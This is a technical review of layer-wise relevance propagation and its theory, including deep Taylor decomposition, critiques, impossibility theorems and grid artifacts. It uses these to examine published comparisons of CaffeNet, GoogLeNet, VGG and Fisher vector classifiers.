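The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer whose biases are zero or negative. A positive bias can leave the positive-only rule without a root. For example, if a neuron has contributions 3 and −1 and a bias of 2, shrinking the exciting input to zero leaves −1 + 2 = 1, so the neuron is still active. That input would have to become negative to switch the neuron off, but a ReLU output can't be negative.

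CaffeNet and GoogLeNet do not meet these conditions. For its ImageNet maps, the 2015 paper left both networks unchanged, treated positive biases as additional neurons that absorb relevance, and skipped the normalisation layers. These workarounds are reasonable, but the theorem does not cover them.

Depth requires another assumption, because the relevance of a hidden neuron also depends on the layers above it. The paper writes the relevance of a neuron that pools the activations xⱼ as

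Rₖ = (Σⱼ xⱼ) · cₖ · dₖ

The factor cₖ depends on the type of pooling, and dₖ, the top-down term, carries the relevance from higher layers. Both can change with the activations, but Montavon and colleagues argue that they change only weakly and treat them as constants. In the two-input network, the factor for h₁ is exactly constant. The relevance of h₁ is 4, twice its activation, and the factor 2 is its weight in the output. With more layers above h₁, the factor would generally vary with the image.

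The assumption matters for the claim that each share is a term in a Taylor expansion, but it does not affect consistency, because the positive-only rule conserves any non-negative relevance regardless of its source. The paper also proposes avoiding the assumption by training small additional models to predict each neuron's relevance from the activations in the layer below. On the digit task, maps made with and without these models were of similar quality, so the simpler procedure without them was used for large networks.

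### The objection to the root points

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examines whether the root points are legitimate. A ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, and the inputs reachable from an image without such a switch form the image's linear region. A first-order expansion is exact within that region, but its error has no bound outside it. The paper proves that expanding the network layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which a root may lie, and in deep networks this region can be tiny.

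The propagation rules compute their roots from a formula that ignores the region. This causes no problem in the two-input network, where every root in the table lies on the edge of the region that contains the input. Sixt and Landgraf then tried the basic, gamma, w-squared and positive-only rules on a random network with three layers of ten neurons. Each rule placed some roots in the wrong region. Some roots gave the same output as the original input, so the difference between the root and the input could not explain the score. One small untrained network is enough for a counterexample, but we can't infer from it how large the error is in CaffeNet or GoogLeNet.

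Their second argument is more damaging because it applies even if every root is in the right region. If the root stays the same throughout a region, the layer-by-layer procedure reduces to the network's gradient multiplied by the difference between input and root. This is a problem for a method meant to improve on the gradient. If the root moves with the input, the formula also includes the root's rate of change, and a suitable choice of root can then produce any map. They call the theory "clearly insufficient" because it can justify anything.

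They also object that the constant term cannot be the same for all images, because a different image can have a completely different score. At best it is constant within one linear region, which raises the problem with the roots again.

The 2015 paper partly anticipates this last point by presenting the constant as an approximation. In the CLEVR-XAI paper, the LRP group responded to an earlier criticism by Sixt that the loss of dependence on higher layers might become serious only in very deep networks. This response concerns how the maps behave and does not address the derivation. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview, co-written by Samek, that still gave LRP's "theoretical underpinning" as a reason to trust it.

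The critique argues convincingly that deep Taylor decomposition is not a reason to trust a relevance map. Whether the maps are faithful has to be tested by experiment. Theoretical work on LRP has also continued on other questions, such as how large relevance values can get and whether averages of maps converge (*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, 2025).

### The basic rule and the gradient

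In the two-input network, the basic rule gave each input its value times the slope of the score, which is also what the gradient times input method gives. The two methods agree in every ReLU network without biases, and this can be proved without root points.

The proof works down from the output. Assume that the relevance of each neuron j is its activation times its slope, Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the slope of the score with respect to aⱼ. The basic rule gives input i

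Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) aⱼgⱼ

For an active neuron, aⱼ and zⱼ are equal and cancel. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on and contributes nothing to the slope. This leaves xᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ, summed over active neurons only, which is the input times its slope. The same step then applies to the next layer down.

These products add up to the score because doubling all the inputs of a bias-free ReLU network doubles its output. In the two-input network, the inputs (2, 4) give a score of 10. Montavon and colleagues note in their 2017 tutorial that such a network has a root arbitrarily close to the all-zero input, in the same linear region as the image, so a single Taylor expansion of the whole network is exact. In this special case, the theory holds without a layer-by-layer argument, and the expansion gives gradient times input.

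Ancona and colleagues prove the equivalence for the epsilon rule with a negligible ε. Their version also holds with biases if the denominator includes the bias, but the relevances then need not add up to the score. A large ε breaks the equivalence, as in the earlier example, where ε = 1 gave the values 3.5 and −0.33.

The type of neuron matters too. The epsilon rule replaces the slope of each neuron with the ratio of its output to its input. For an active ReLU, both are 1. A sigmoid neuron, which maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, has an output of about 0.525 at input 0.1, so the ratio is 5.25 while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the rule failed to give meaningful maps for such neurons. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) confirms the ReLU result by comparing how the two methods divide up the joint effects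 of several inputs.

Ancona and colleagues also examine whether relevance predicts the effect of removing pixels, meaning that the relevance of any group of pixels equals the drop in the score when that group is set to zero. They prove that gradient times input, the epsilon rule and three other methods achieve this for groups of every size only if the network behaves linearly.

In the two-input network, no map with one relevance per input can both match the removal effects and add up to 5, whichever rule produced it. The removal effects are 3 and −1, which add up to 2.

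### Same function, different map

The gradient depends only on the function a network computes. Gradient times input is therefore implementation invariant, which means that two networks that always give the same output get the same map. Most other LRP rules lack this property.

The function h = x₁ + x₂ has the value 2 at the point (1, 1), where the positive-only rule gives each input a relevance of 1. A second network can compute the same function for non-negative inputs by copying x₁ into two neurons, a and a′, copying x₂ into a neuron b, and computing h = 2a − a′ + b. At (1, 1), the positive contributions are now 2 from a and 1 from b, so a gets two thirds of the relevance, b gets one third and a′ gets none. The relevance map changes from (1, 1) to (4/3, 2/3).

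| Rule | h = x₁ + x₂ | h = 2a − a′ + b |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | (1, 1) | (1.09, 0.91) |
| Positive-only rule | (1, 1) | (1.33, 0.67) |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | (1, 1) | (0.67, 1.33) |

(The last row uses the basic rule for neurons without negative contributions.) The positive-only rule now ranks x₁ first, and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 ranks x₂ first, although the two inputs play identical roles in the function. This happens because these rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. That makes them less noisy, but it also means that two paths that cancel in the network no longer cancel in the map. The input with no effect on the score in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* got its relevance in the same way.

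CaffeNet and GoogLeNet compute different functions, so their relevance maps should differ somewhat. But with the rules people use in practice, some of the difference may come from each network's architecture, even where both respond to the image in the same way. The toy example doesn't show how large this effect is for these two networks.

The proposed remedy is canonisation, which rewrites a network in a standard form before applying LRP, without changing its output. This usually means folding batch normalisation into the neighbouring layer. For example, suppose a layer computes s = x₁ − 2x₂, the normalisation multiplies s by −1, and a ReLU follows. At (1, 1), s is −1 and the output is 1. If the positive-only rule treats the normalisation as a separate layer, it passes all the relevance to s and then to x₁, the only input with a positive contribution to s, even though x₁ lowers the output.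 After folding, the weights are −1 and 2, and all the relevance goes to x₂, which raises the output.

Canonisation thus removes some serious errors, but only those that someone has written a rewriting step for. Folding normalisation constants would not change either version of h. A step that merges identical neurons would fix that case, but two nearly identical neurons cannot be merged without changing the function.

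### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution can tell a user what happens to the score when a feature changes. (The paper appeared in PNAS in 2024.) Their theorems apply to methods with two properties:

- Complete: the attributions add up to the score minus the average score over a set of baseline inputs, such as a single black image.
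- Linear: if the function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the image, has both properties. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, also has both.

Suppose an image has a single pixel with value x = 1, and the baseline is x = 0. One network computes x. Another computes 4·max(0, x) − 6·max(0, x − 0.5), which rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and falls to 1 at x = 1. Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual pixel value, so a complete method must give the pixel an attribution of 1 in both cases, even though brightening it slightly would raise the first score and lower the second.

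The general theorem shows that any attribution value can occur with any behaviour near the image if the class of possible models is rich enough. The class must contain functions that have the chosen behaviour near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere, which ordinary ReLU networks can represent. The baseline must also include values outside that neighbourhood. Under these conditions, no test based on the attribution alone can guarantee a better trade-off between false alarms and misses than random guessing. This is a worst-case result over all models in the class, so it does not show that the method fails on a particular trained network.

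LRP is not covered, for reasons that differ from rule to rule:

- The basic rule is linear. In ReLU networks without biases it is also complete relative to an all-zero baseline, but these networks are not a rich enough class, and they cannot compute the second function above. With biases the class is rich enough, but the rule is no longer complete. For the second function it gives −2 instead of 1, and the minus sign correctly indicates that the score is falling.
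- The epsilon rule loses relevance, so it is not complete.
- The positive-only, alpha-beta and gamma rules are not linear. For x₁ − x₂ at (3, 1), the positive-only rule gives x₁ the whole score of 2, whereas x₁ on its own would get 3. Because their maps depend on the wiring, these rules are not even attribution methods in the theorem's sense, which requires the map to depend only on the function, the baseline and the input.

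The positive-only rule still fails to distinguish the two one-pixel networks, as a complete and linear method does, because it gives the pixel a relevance of 1 in both. Any rule that conserves relevance exactly must do this when there is only one input.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the plain gradient but not LRP. The gradient has the same sign as the relevance from LRP's basic rule wherever a pixel value is positive. On three sets of small images, the gradient and all the other methods tested were close to random guessing at predicting the effect of changing single pixels by up to a tenth of their range. The test is weak evidence about larger regions, and it concerns changes to the image, whereas a decomposition is meant to explain the current score. Still, many people read a red patch as a prediction of what would happen if that patch changed, and none of the proofs support that reading.

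*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to individual features cannot.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the more direct method of changing the feature and rerunning the model many times. In their example, ten pixels might contain a watermark, and the model's output cannot change faster than its input. Testing whether a 5% change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1% would take about 20,000 runs. The test would detect a real effect over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. No relevance map offers this guarantee, though 20,000 runs is a lot of computation for ten pixels.

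## Maps of AlexNet-like networks and GoogLeNet side by side

Between 2015 and 2017, the group behind LRP published three comparisons of CaffeNet's relevance maps with GoogLeNet's. The group favoured GoogLeNet in all three, but its reasons are hard to reconcile. It also compared a CaffeNet-based network with an older kind of classifier, and other researchers compared AlexNet with VGG-16.

### Photographs from the web

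The first comparison is in the deep Taylor paper. Montavon and colleagues used eight photographs from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons, one for each of the classes frog, shark, cat, sheep, matchstick, motorcycle, scooter and stupa (a Buddhist monument). For both networks, they applied the box rule at the pixels and the positive-only rule in all higher layers.

The relevance maps covered whole objects, whereas sensitivity analysis put most of its weight on a few pixels. They marked the shark's dorsal fin, the cat's head, the flame above the matchsticks, both frogs and the motorcycle's wheels, and mostly ignored the grass behind the motorcycle. In the sheep and scooter pictures, a good deal of relevance fell on the background. The paper attributes this to the pictures, in which the sheep overlap in front of something of the same colour and the scooter stands in a busy street.

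Montavon and colleagues compare the two sets of maps by eye. They find a "high level of similarity", which they take as a sign that the method works regardless of architecture. They also call GoogLeNet's maps "of better quality", with more relevance on the truly relevant parts, and attribute this to GoogLeNet's higher accuracy.

The similarity could mean that the two networks rely on the same parts of each picture. It could also come from the positive-only rule. Maps made with this rule hardly depend on the class even within one network, so we should expect some similarity between networks even if they use different evidence. The claim about quality has a different problem, because we use the map to find out which parts are truly relevant to a network. A person who decides this in advance is rating how plausible the map looks.

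The most certain result comes from a ninth picture, of a volcano. The maps followed the volcano's outline, and enlarging them showed relevance on both sides of the edge, which makes sense because a filter needs both sides to detect an edge. The enlarged maps also showed the stride of each network's first layer, 4 pixels in CaffeNet and 2 in GoogLeNet. This difference between the maps comes from the stride and has nothing to do with what either network learned about volcanoes.

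### Animal faces

In the workshop paper *Analyzing and Validating Neural Networks Predictions*, Binder, Samek and colleagues (2016) report noticing that GoogLeNet "tends to focus more on faces" of animals than CaffeNet does, and show a few examples. They add that an animal's face usually distinguishes it better than its body shape or fur. Samek and colleagues then took this tendency as a sign that GoogLeNet focuses better.

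Samek and colleagues write that they saw the effect "for many animal images", but they don't say how many, or out of how many. Without those numbers, we can't tell a strong pattern, such as 20 cases out of 25, from almost none, such as 20 out of 200. Neither paper measures how much relevance falls on the face, although the workshop paper recommends adding up relevance over regions and whole datasets, and reports such sums for another pair of classifiers.

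The remark about faces is also untested. A zebra's coat is surely a better cue than its face, though the remark may hold for many other animals.

These maps used α = 2 and β = 1, which Samek and colleagues say produces "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". The comparison may also be unfair because this rule's effect depends on depth. A neuron with both exciting and inhibiting inputs passes down positive shares totalling twice its relevance and negative shares equal in size to its relevance, so the absolute amount triples at each step. Many of these shares cancel in the layer below, but GoogLeNet has 22 layers with weights and CaffeNet has eight, so relevance at a few positions in GoogLeNet can grow much more at the expense of the rest. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues found the positive-only rule more stable for GoogLeNet.

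The group called the two networks' maps highly similar under the positive-only rule and clearly different under α = 2. The pictures also changed, so the rule may not have caused the difference. Attributing the sparser map to GoogLeNet's training would require drawing both networks' maps for the same pictures under both rules. The group knew that settings matter. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Binder, Bach and colleagues, 2016) applied LRP to these same two architectures to demonstrate how the parameters change the explanation.

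### Human faces

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared networks that estimate age and gender from photographs. They used Adience, a set of 26,580 photographs of 2,284 people, in which each photograph is labelled with one of two genders and one of eight age groups. Each photograph comes in two versions. In one, the face is only rotated until it is level, and in the other it is also warped to move its features towards standard positions. The networks classified gender most accurately when they started from weights already trained on ImageNet and then trained on both versions. CaffeNet reached 90.6%, GoogLeNet 91.7% and VGG-16 92.6%.

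In all three networks' maps, relevance for women was mainly on the hairline and eyes, and relevance for men was on the lower half of the face. CaffeNet's maps concentrated more on isolated features, especially for men. They also had more negative relevance, which the paper takes as a sign that CaffeNet was less certain.

The team again used different rules from those in the earlier comparisons. They applied the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 in the fully connected layers and used α = 2, β = 1 in the convolutional layers. In some of the lowest layers, they spread relevance evenly over each neuron's inputs so that the networks' different filter sizes would not show in the maps. They took this idea from *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016), which controlled a map's resolution by choosing where the even spreading begins.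 The two earlier comparisons did not use this method. The even spreading seems to have worked only partly, because the caption under the maps still attributes the smoother ones to smaller filters and strides.

The group treats more concentrated maps as a strength when GoogLeNet produces them for animals, but as a weakness when CaffeNet produces them for human faces. Both findings can be true, since GoogLeNet might rely on the face rather than the body, and on the whole face rather than parts of it. But the group interprets the maps in favor of the more accurate network both times, and it is hard to think of a map that would have counted against that network. If GoogLeNet's maps of human faces had been the more concentrated ones, someone could have called that better focus too.

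#### The same network with different starting weights

The paper's more informative comparison is between two versions of GoogLeNet, one starting from random weights and the other from ImageNet weights, both then trained on Adience. In the first version's maps, relevance was on single features: eyebrows and lips for women, and the nose, chin and uncovered ears for men. In the second version's maps, it covered larger parts of the face. When trained on the mixed photographs, the first version reached 89.7% accuracy and the second 91.7%.

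The two versions of GoogLeNet have the same layers, filters and strides, so the difference between their maps must come from the weights. If the maps are accurate, reliance on isolated features is not peculiar to CaffeNet's architecture, because GoogLeNet also shows it after poorer training. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw something similar in VGG-16 on the age task. The version that started from ImageNet weights was more affected by clothing and background than one that started from weights trained on IMDB-WIKI, a collection of about half a million faces with known ages. On the mixed photographs, the ImageNet version was 56.5% accurate and the IMDB-WIKI version was 62.8% accurate.

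One of the paper's experiments bears on this without using maps at all. The team trained networks on one version of the photographs and tested them on the other. A network that depends on a few features in fixed positions should suffer more from the change than one that uses the whole face. For networks trained on the warped faces, the gender accuracies were as follows:

| Network and starting weights | Tested on warped faces | Tested on rotated faces | Loss in points |
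|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet, random | 87.4% | 80.5% | 6.9 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 89.9% | 84.5% | 5.4 |
| GoogLeNet, random | 87.9% | 83.5% | 4.4 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 91.0% | 89.6% | 1.4 |

The pretrained GoogLeNet loses the least accuracy, as its maps suggest it would, and CaffeNet loses more than GoogLeNet from either starting point. This supports the claim about isolated features better than the maps alone do, but still only indirectly, because a loss of accuracy does not show which features a network used. Pretraining on a million varied photographs could also make a network more tolerant of distortion for reasons that have little to do with how much of the face it uses.

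CaffeNet's accuracy also benefited less from pretraining. On the age task with mixed photographs, ImageNet weights lowered it from 54.3% to 52.8%, while GoogLeNet's rose from 56.2% to 58.5%. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that CaffeNet's ImageNet weights were a worse starting point. If so, part of the difference between the two networks' face maps comes from how well each had learned ImageNet.

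### Objects and their context

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a CaffeNet adapted to the PASCAL VOC photographs with a Fisher vector classifier, a leading design before deep networks became dominant. Their comparison did not include GoogLeNet, but it quantified its relevance maps more than the GoogLeNet comparison did.

A Fisher vector classifier first computes local descriptors, each a list of D numbers summarising a small patch of the image. A statistical model, fitted beforehand to descriptors from the training images, represents the typical kinds of patch as a mixture of K bell-shaped distributions. For each descriptor and distribution, the classifier calculates how strongly the two match, how far the descriptor is from the distribution's mean, and how the square of that distance compares with the distribution's variance. This gives (1 + 2D)K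 values per descriptor. The classifier averages these values over all the patches, rescales the result, and computes a weighted sum as the class score. Averaging discards each patch's position, so the classifier has little information for recognising an object by its overall shape.

Bach and colleagues extended LRP to this design. Their method divides the score among the values of the Fisher vector, passes each value's relevance to the descriptors that contributed to it, and spreads each descriptor's relevance evenly over its patch.

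#### The outside-inside relevance ratio

To measure how much a classifier relies on context, they compare the average relevance per pixel outside and inside the box around the object:

μ = [(1/|P_out|) Σ_{q∈P_out} R_q] / [(1/|P_in|) Σ_{p∈P_in} R_p]

P_out and P_in are the sets of pixels outside and inside the box, and |P| is the number of pixels in a set. At μ = 1, relevance is as dense outside the box as inside it. A value near zero means nearly all the relevance is inside the box.

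Because μ compares relevance per pixel outside and inside the box, it can be low even when much of the relevance lies on the context. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, the box covers 2,000 of them, and the total relevance of 8 is split equally between inside and outside. The densities are 4/8,000 = 0.0005 outside and 4/2,000 = 0.002 inside, so μ is only 0.25 although half of the relevance is outside the box. The box may also contain context. Bach and colleagues mention aeroplanes photographed at take-off, which are slim and angled, so much of the box is sky. They describe μ as a measure of positive relevance, but the printed formula includes negative values, which could cancel positive ones.

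They computed the ratio for all 20 VOC classes. The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the network. Its ratios were particularly high for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear with water or sky, and for indoor objects such as chairs, sofas, dining tables and potted plants. The network's lowest ratios were for aeroplanes, birds, sheep, dogs, cars, cats and television monitors. The network also used much more context for chairs and sofas, as Samek and colleagues point out.

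Some of the gap between the classifiers may come from how the maps were made. Spreading relevance evenly over a patch blurs the map, and when relevance is denser inside the box than outside, blurring moves the ratio towards 1. The Fisher vector maps used a large constant, ε = 100, because it performed best in a test that removed parts of the image. Bach and colleagues list three settings for the network: ε = 1, ε = 100, and α = 2 with β = 1. The ratio is therefore better for comparing classes within one classifier than for comparing the two classifiers.

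#### Sheep and boats

Bach and colleagues used the maps to explain why the network did better on some classes than on others. They measured performance by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images that contain a class above those that don't.

| Class | Fisher vectors | CaffeNet-based network | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% | 34.87 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 24.46 |
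| Potted plant | 28.62% | 49.99% | 21.37 |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 6.32 |
| Car | 80.96% | 86.30% | 5.34 |
| Sofa | 49.31% | 49.48% | 0.17 |
| Chair | 51.92% | 51.04% | −0.88 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% | 12.13 |

The paper shows two photographs of sheep. The Fisher vector maps had positive relevance on the wool and the grass and negative relevance on a person's face. In the network's maps, much of the relevance was along the outline of the sheep, with none on the grass, the face or the wool. Bach and colleagues conclude that the network's large advantage comes mostly from being able to model the exact shape of a sheep.

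Two photographs are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the classifiers differed in other ways that could explain the gap. The network had first trained on ImageNet, while the Fisher vector classifier learned only from VOC images. The network also received images at a lower resolution, which the authors give as a reason it made little use of the wool.

The sheep class also shows a weakness of the ratio. The Fisher vector classifier's maps indicate that it mainly recognises wool. Because the wool lies inside the box, the classifier has a low ratio for this class, which would normally suggest that it recognises the animal.

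The boat case is better documented. On two typical photographs, the Fisher vector maps put most of the relevance on the water, and the network's maps put most of it on the boat. Bach and colleagues then averaged maps over a larger random sample of boat images in landscape format. The Fisher vector average was concentrated in the lower part of the frame, where the water usually is, and the network's average in the middle, where the boat usually is. Since the sample was random, the result can't come from picking convenient examples. They expect the Fisher vector classifier to do much worse on boats out of the water, despite its respectable average precision on the test set. That is a clear prediction, but the paper does not try it out. (It does edit a picture in a third case, the horses with the copyright tag.)

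The paper's more general claim is that good performance and little use of context go together. It reports that the network did significantly better than Fisher vectors on all the classes where the network's own ratio was lowest. The precisions support this for birds, sheep, dogs and cats. Cars are also among these classes, but the network's advantage there was 5.34 points, which is smaller than the 6.32 points for boats that the paper treats as a minor difference. Potted plants are not among them, although the network's advantage there was over 21 points. Chairs and sofas fit the claim, because the network used much context on both and hardly differed from Fisher vectors in precision. There may be a tendency overall, but the paper does not calculate a correlation.

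### AlexNet and VGG-16 on different answers

Li, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond saliency*, tried to explain why VGG-16 is more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet. AlexNet's top prediction was wrong for 42.9% of images, and VGG-16's for 27%. They chose images that AlexNet got wrong and VGG-16 got right, and the paper shows nine. In one, a red bus is parked in front of some buildings. VGG-16 classified the image as "coach", and its map marked only the bus. AlexNet classified it as "cinema", and its map marked parts of both the bus and the buildings. Li and colleagues infer that AlexNet mistook the bus for the illuminated sign over a cinema entrance, and that VGG-16 is more accurate because it is better at separating objects.

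The two maps are hard to compare because each explains its own network's top answer. AlexNet's map shows evidence for "cinema" and VGG-16's shows evidence for "coach", so it is not surprising that only AlexNet's includes the buildings. A fair comparison would explain the same class in both networks, which LRP allows. The choice of images also makes the comparison less fair, because it leaves out every image that AlexNet got right and VGG-16 got wrong. In VGG-16's own mistakes, the paper finds the opposite fault to AlexNet's, where the network picks out a single object and ignores the context.

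Li and colleagues also passed the LRP maps through a model of human visual attention, which keeps regions that stand out from their surroundings and suppresses the rest. They added this step because AlexNet's LRP map of a grand piano marked many pixels outside the piano. If AlexNet did use those pixels, the filter removed the evidence. Their numerical test measures plausibility and can't show whether AlexNet used them, because it scores maps by how closely they resemble what the same attention model marks in the original photograph. On 500 random images, the filtered maps scored 1.7 times as high as plain LRP maps on average.

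### Depth, accuracy and filter size

Samek and Müller (2017) state in *Tutorial on Interpretable Machine Learning* that a heatmap depends on both the classifier and the explanation method, and that comparing classifiers therefore requires an objective measure of heatmap quality. None of the three comparisons between CaffeNet and GoogLeNet applied such a measure to its two sets of maps.

Even perfect maps would not show why two networks differ. GoogLeNet is deeper and more accurate than CaffeNet, has smaller filters and a smaller stride in its first layer, and lacks the large fully connected layers. Any of these could explain any difference between the two. Lapuschkin and colleagues observe that depth is associated with both accuracy on faces and the structure visible in the maps, but they show maps for only three networks, and accuracy doesn't always increase with depth. VGG-16 was more accurate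 than GoogLeNet on gender, although it has 16 layers with weights and GoogLeNet has 22.

Some of these factors can be held fixed. The two versions of GoogLeNet differ only in training. Samek and Müller present two text classifiers with almost equal accuracy, 80.19% and 80.10%, to ask whether classifiers that perform equally well use the same strategy, so accuracy can't explain a difference between their maps. In the comparisons of CaffeNet with GoogLeNet, only the pictures and the rule are the same.

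The maps are still useful as a source of hypotheses, but testing a hypothesis requires an experiment. For example, if GoogLeNet depends more on animal faces than CaffeNet does, covering the face should lower GoogLeNet's score by more than it lowers CaffeNet's, relative to covering an equally large part of the body.

### Larger comparisons since 2020

Later studies have covered more architectures, though for different purposes. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* tested explanation methods on GoogLeNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and other networks. The general trends among the methods held across these architectures. LRP localised objects better than all the other methods only with carefully chosen rules and parameters, and its results were sensitive to the architecture. This supports the suspicion that a single rule does not suit CaffeNet and GoogLeNet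 equally well.

*Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures* (2023) cut out the regions marked by one network's map and gave them to a network with a different architecture, trained on the same data. The second network could still classify them, with a slight drop in accuracy when one network was a transformer and the other convolutional. The marked regions therefore contain evidence that both kinds of network can use. However, the two networks' maps may still mark different regions, and a map that only outlined the object would probably pass this test too.

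*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) directly measured how well maps agree, in networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people. It used Grad-CAM, which draws its map at a late layer and enlarges it. Maps from different architectures correlated moderately on average, and much less than maps from variants of the same architecture. Two closely related VGG networks also produced different maps. The method and task differ from those of the LRP papers, so the averages do not carry over to CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. The variation between images matters more here, because the maps agreed strongly on some images and weakly on others. If maps from CaffeNet and GoogLeNet vary as much, a few chosen photographs could make the two networks look either highly similar or clearly different.

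## What makes a relevance map coarse or fine

The stride of each network's first layer set the grid spacing in the enlarged volcano maps. Users can also make a map coarser, because LRP lets them stop following the weights at any layer and spread the remaining relevance evenly. A difference between two maps is evidence of what the networks learned only if it remains after accounting for both the stride and the user's settings.

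### How many filter positions cover a pixel

CaffeNet applies its 11×11 filters at every fourth pixel, which gives a 55×55 grid of positions. Along one row of the image, the filter starts at columns 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on, and covers 11 columns from each start. Columns 12, 13 and 14 each lie under three filters, which start at 4, 8 and 12. Column 15 lies under only two, because the filter that starts at 4 ends at column 14. The counts 3, 3, 3, 2 then repeat across the image.

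The same happens vertically, and the two counts multiply, so a CaffeNet pixel away from the border lies under 4, 6 or 9 filter positions.

| Network | First-layer filter and stride | Grid of positions | Positions per axis | Positions in all | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 11×11, stride 4 | 55×55 | 2 or 3 | 4, 6 or 9 | 2.25 |
| GoogLeNet | 7×7, stride 2 | 112×112 | 3 or 4 | 9, 12 or 16 | 1.78 |
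| VGG-16 | 3×3, stride 1 | 224×224 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

These counts become visible under even spreading, a rule that ignores the filter's weights and divides each position's relevance equally among the pixels in its patch. If every filter position in CaffeNet's first layer has relevance 1, each passes 1/121 to each of its pixels. In every 4×4 block of the image, nine pixels then receive 9/121, six receive 6/121 and one receives 4/121, for a total of 1. Although the first layer's relevance was uniform, the map has a grid of fainter lines, 4 pixels apart, where relevance is lower, and it is lowest where the lines cross.

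GoogLeNet's map has a weaker grid with a spacing of 2 pixels, and VGG-16's has no grid. These differences do not depend on the photograph or on training.

### Grids in maps that follow the weights

The volcano maps showed a grid even though Montavon and colleagues used the box rule, which takes the weights into account, at the pixels. In CaffeNet, columns 0, 4 and 8 of the filter cover a pixel in column 12, while only columns 3 and 7 cover a pixel in column 15. Two neighbouring pixels of the same colour are therefore multiplied by different weights. Unless those weights happen to balance, the relevance varies in a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels.

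*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes the same effect in networks that generate images. These networks often enlarge a small grid by having each point contribute to a square of pixels in a larger one. If the width of the squares is not divisible by the spacing between their starting points, some pixels receive more contributions than others, and in two dimensions the unevenness is squared. With squares 3 pixels wide at a spacing of 2, some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others. In principle, a network could learn weights that even this out, but the networks examined in the paper rarely did so completely.

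Computing the gradient of a convolutional layer uses the same operation, so the gradient can have the same pattern. Odena and colleagues show this with a generator trained against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns from the gradient passed back through the discriminator. When the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated images had a strong pattern with a period of 2 pixels. With an ordinary first layer, the pattern was very mild. They judged this by eye, but only the first layer differed, so the comparison is good evidence that the stride caused the strong pattern.

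A map made with the basic rule can be faithful in showing such a grid, even though the grid has nothing to do with volcanoes. The gradient is exact, so if it is larger at every second pixel, a small change to those pixels does affect the output more, "for no good reason", in the article's words. Spreading relevance evenly, however, would produce the grid even if the learned weights balanced perfectly.

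Averaging can remove the grid. DeepDream, a program that repeatedly alters a picture by following a network's gradient, produces fewer such patterns if it shifts the picture slightly at each step. Shifting should also work for relevance maps. One could shift the image by 0 to 3 pixels in each direction, compute all 16 CaffeNet maps, shift them back and average them. Another option, which needs less computation, is to average a single map over 4×4 blocks, since every block contains each position relative to the filter grid exactly once. This lowers the resolution, but it treats CaffeNet and GoogLeNet maps the same way.

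### The cut-off point

In their 2016 paper on heatmap resolution, Bach and colleagues made it possible to adjust how many layers spread relevance evenly. They define a cut-off point, below which LRP ignores the weights and divides relevance based only on the receptive field. Above it, LRP works as usual. For a convolutional network, the lowest cut-off replaces the first layer's weights with equal ones, and a higher cut-off does the same for more layers.

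Spreading relevance evenly through a fully connected layer would produce a completely uniform map, because every neuron in the layer takes input from the whole layer below. For such layers, the paper suggests the w-squared rule, which distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

Much of the coarseness in the earlier Fisher vector maps came from a choice about where to stop propagating relevance. Those maps spread each descriptor's relevance over its whole image patch, which had seemed necessary. But the descriptors, known as SIFT, divide the patch into a 4×4 grid of cells and record the strength of brightness changes in eight directions for each cell, and LRP can pass relevance to each of these 128 numbers. Bach and colleagues added up the relevance of the eight numbers in each cell and spread the total over that cell only, which made the map 16 times as fine by area.

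They then drew fine and coarse maps of the Fisher vector classifier and the VOC-trained CaffeNet for photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. The network's maps used the alpha-beta rule with β = 1. Bach and colleagues point out several details in the maps:

- On a picture of a chair, the fine Fisher vector map showed that the classifier mostly used the chair's own structure, which was hard to see in the coarse one.
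- On a picture of a dog in the snow, the Fisher vector classifier responded to black pebbles that looked like eyes, as well as to the dog's eyes. The network responded to an arrangement resembling a dog's face, with a nose below the eyes.
- For the class "chair", the network also used a chandelier, which often appears in the same rooms as chairs.

The paper concludes from such examples that fine maps show which local cues a classifier has learned, and coarse maps show its focus of attention. It suggests using a coarse map to find diseased tissue in a large medical image and a fine map to check the classifier's decision.

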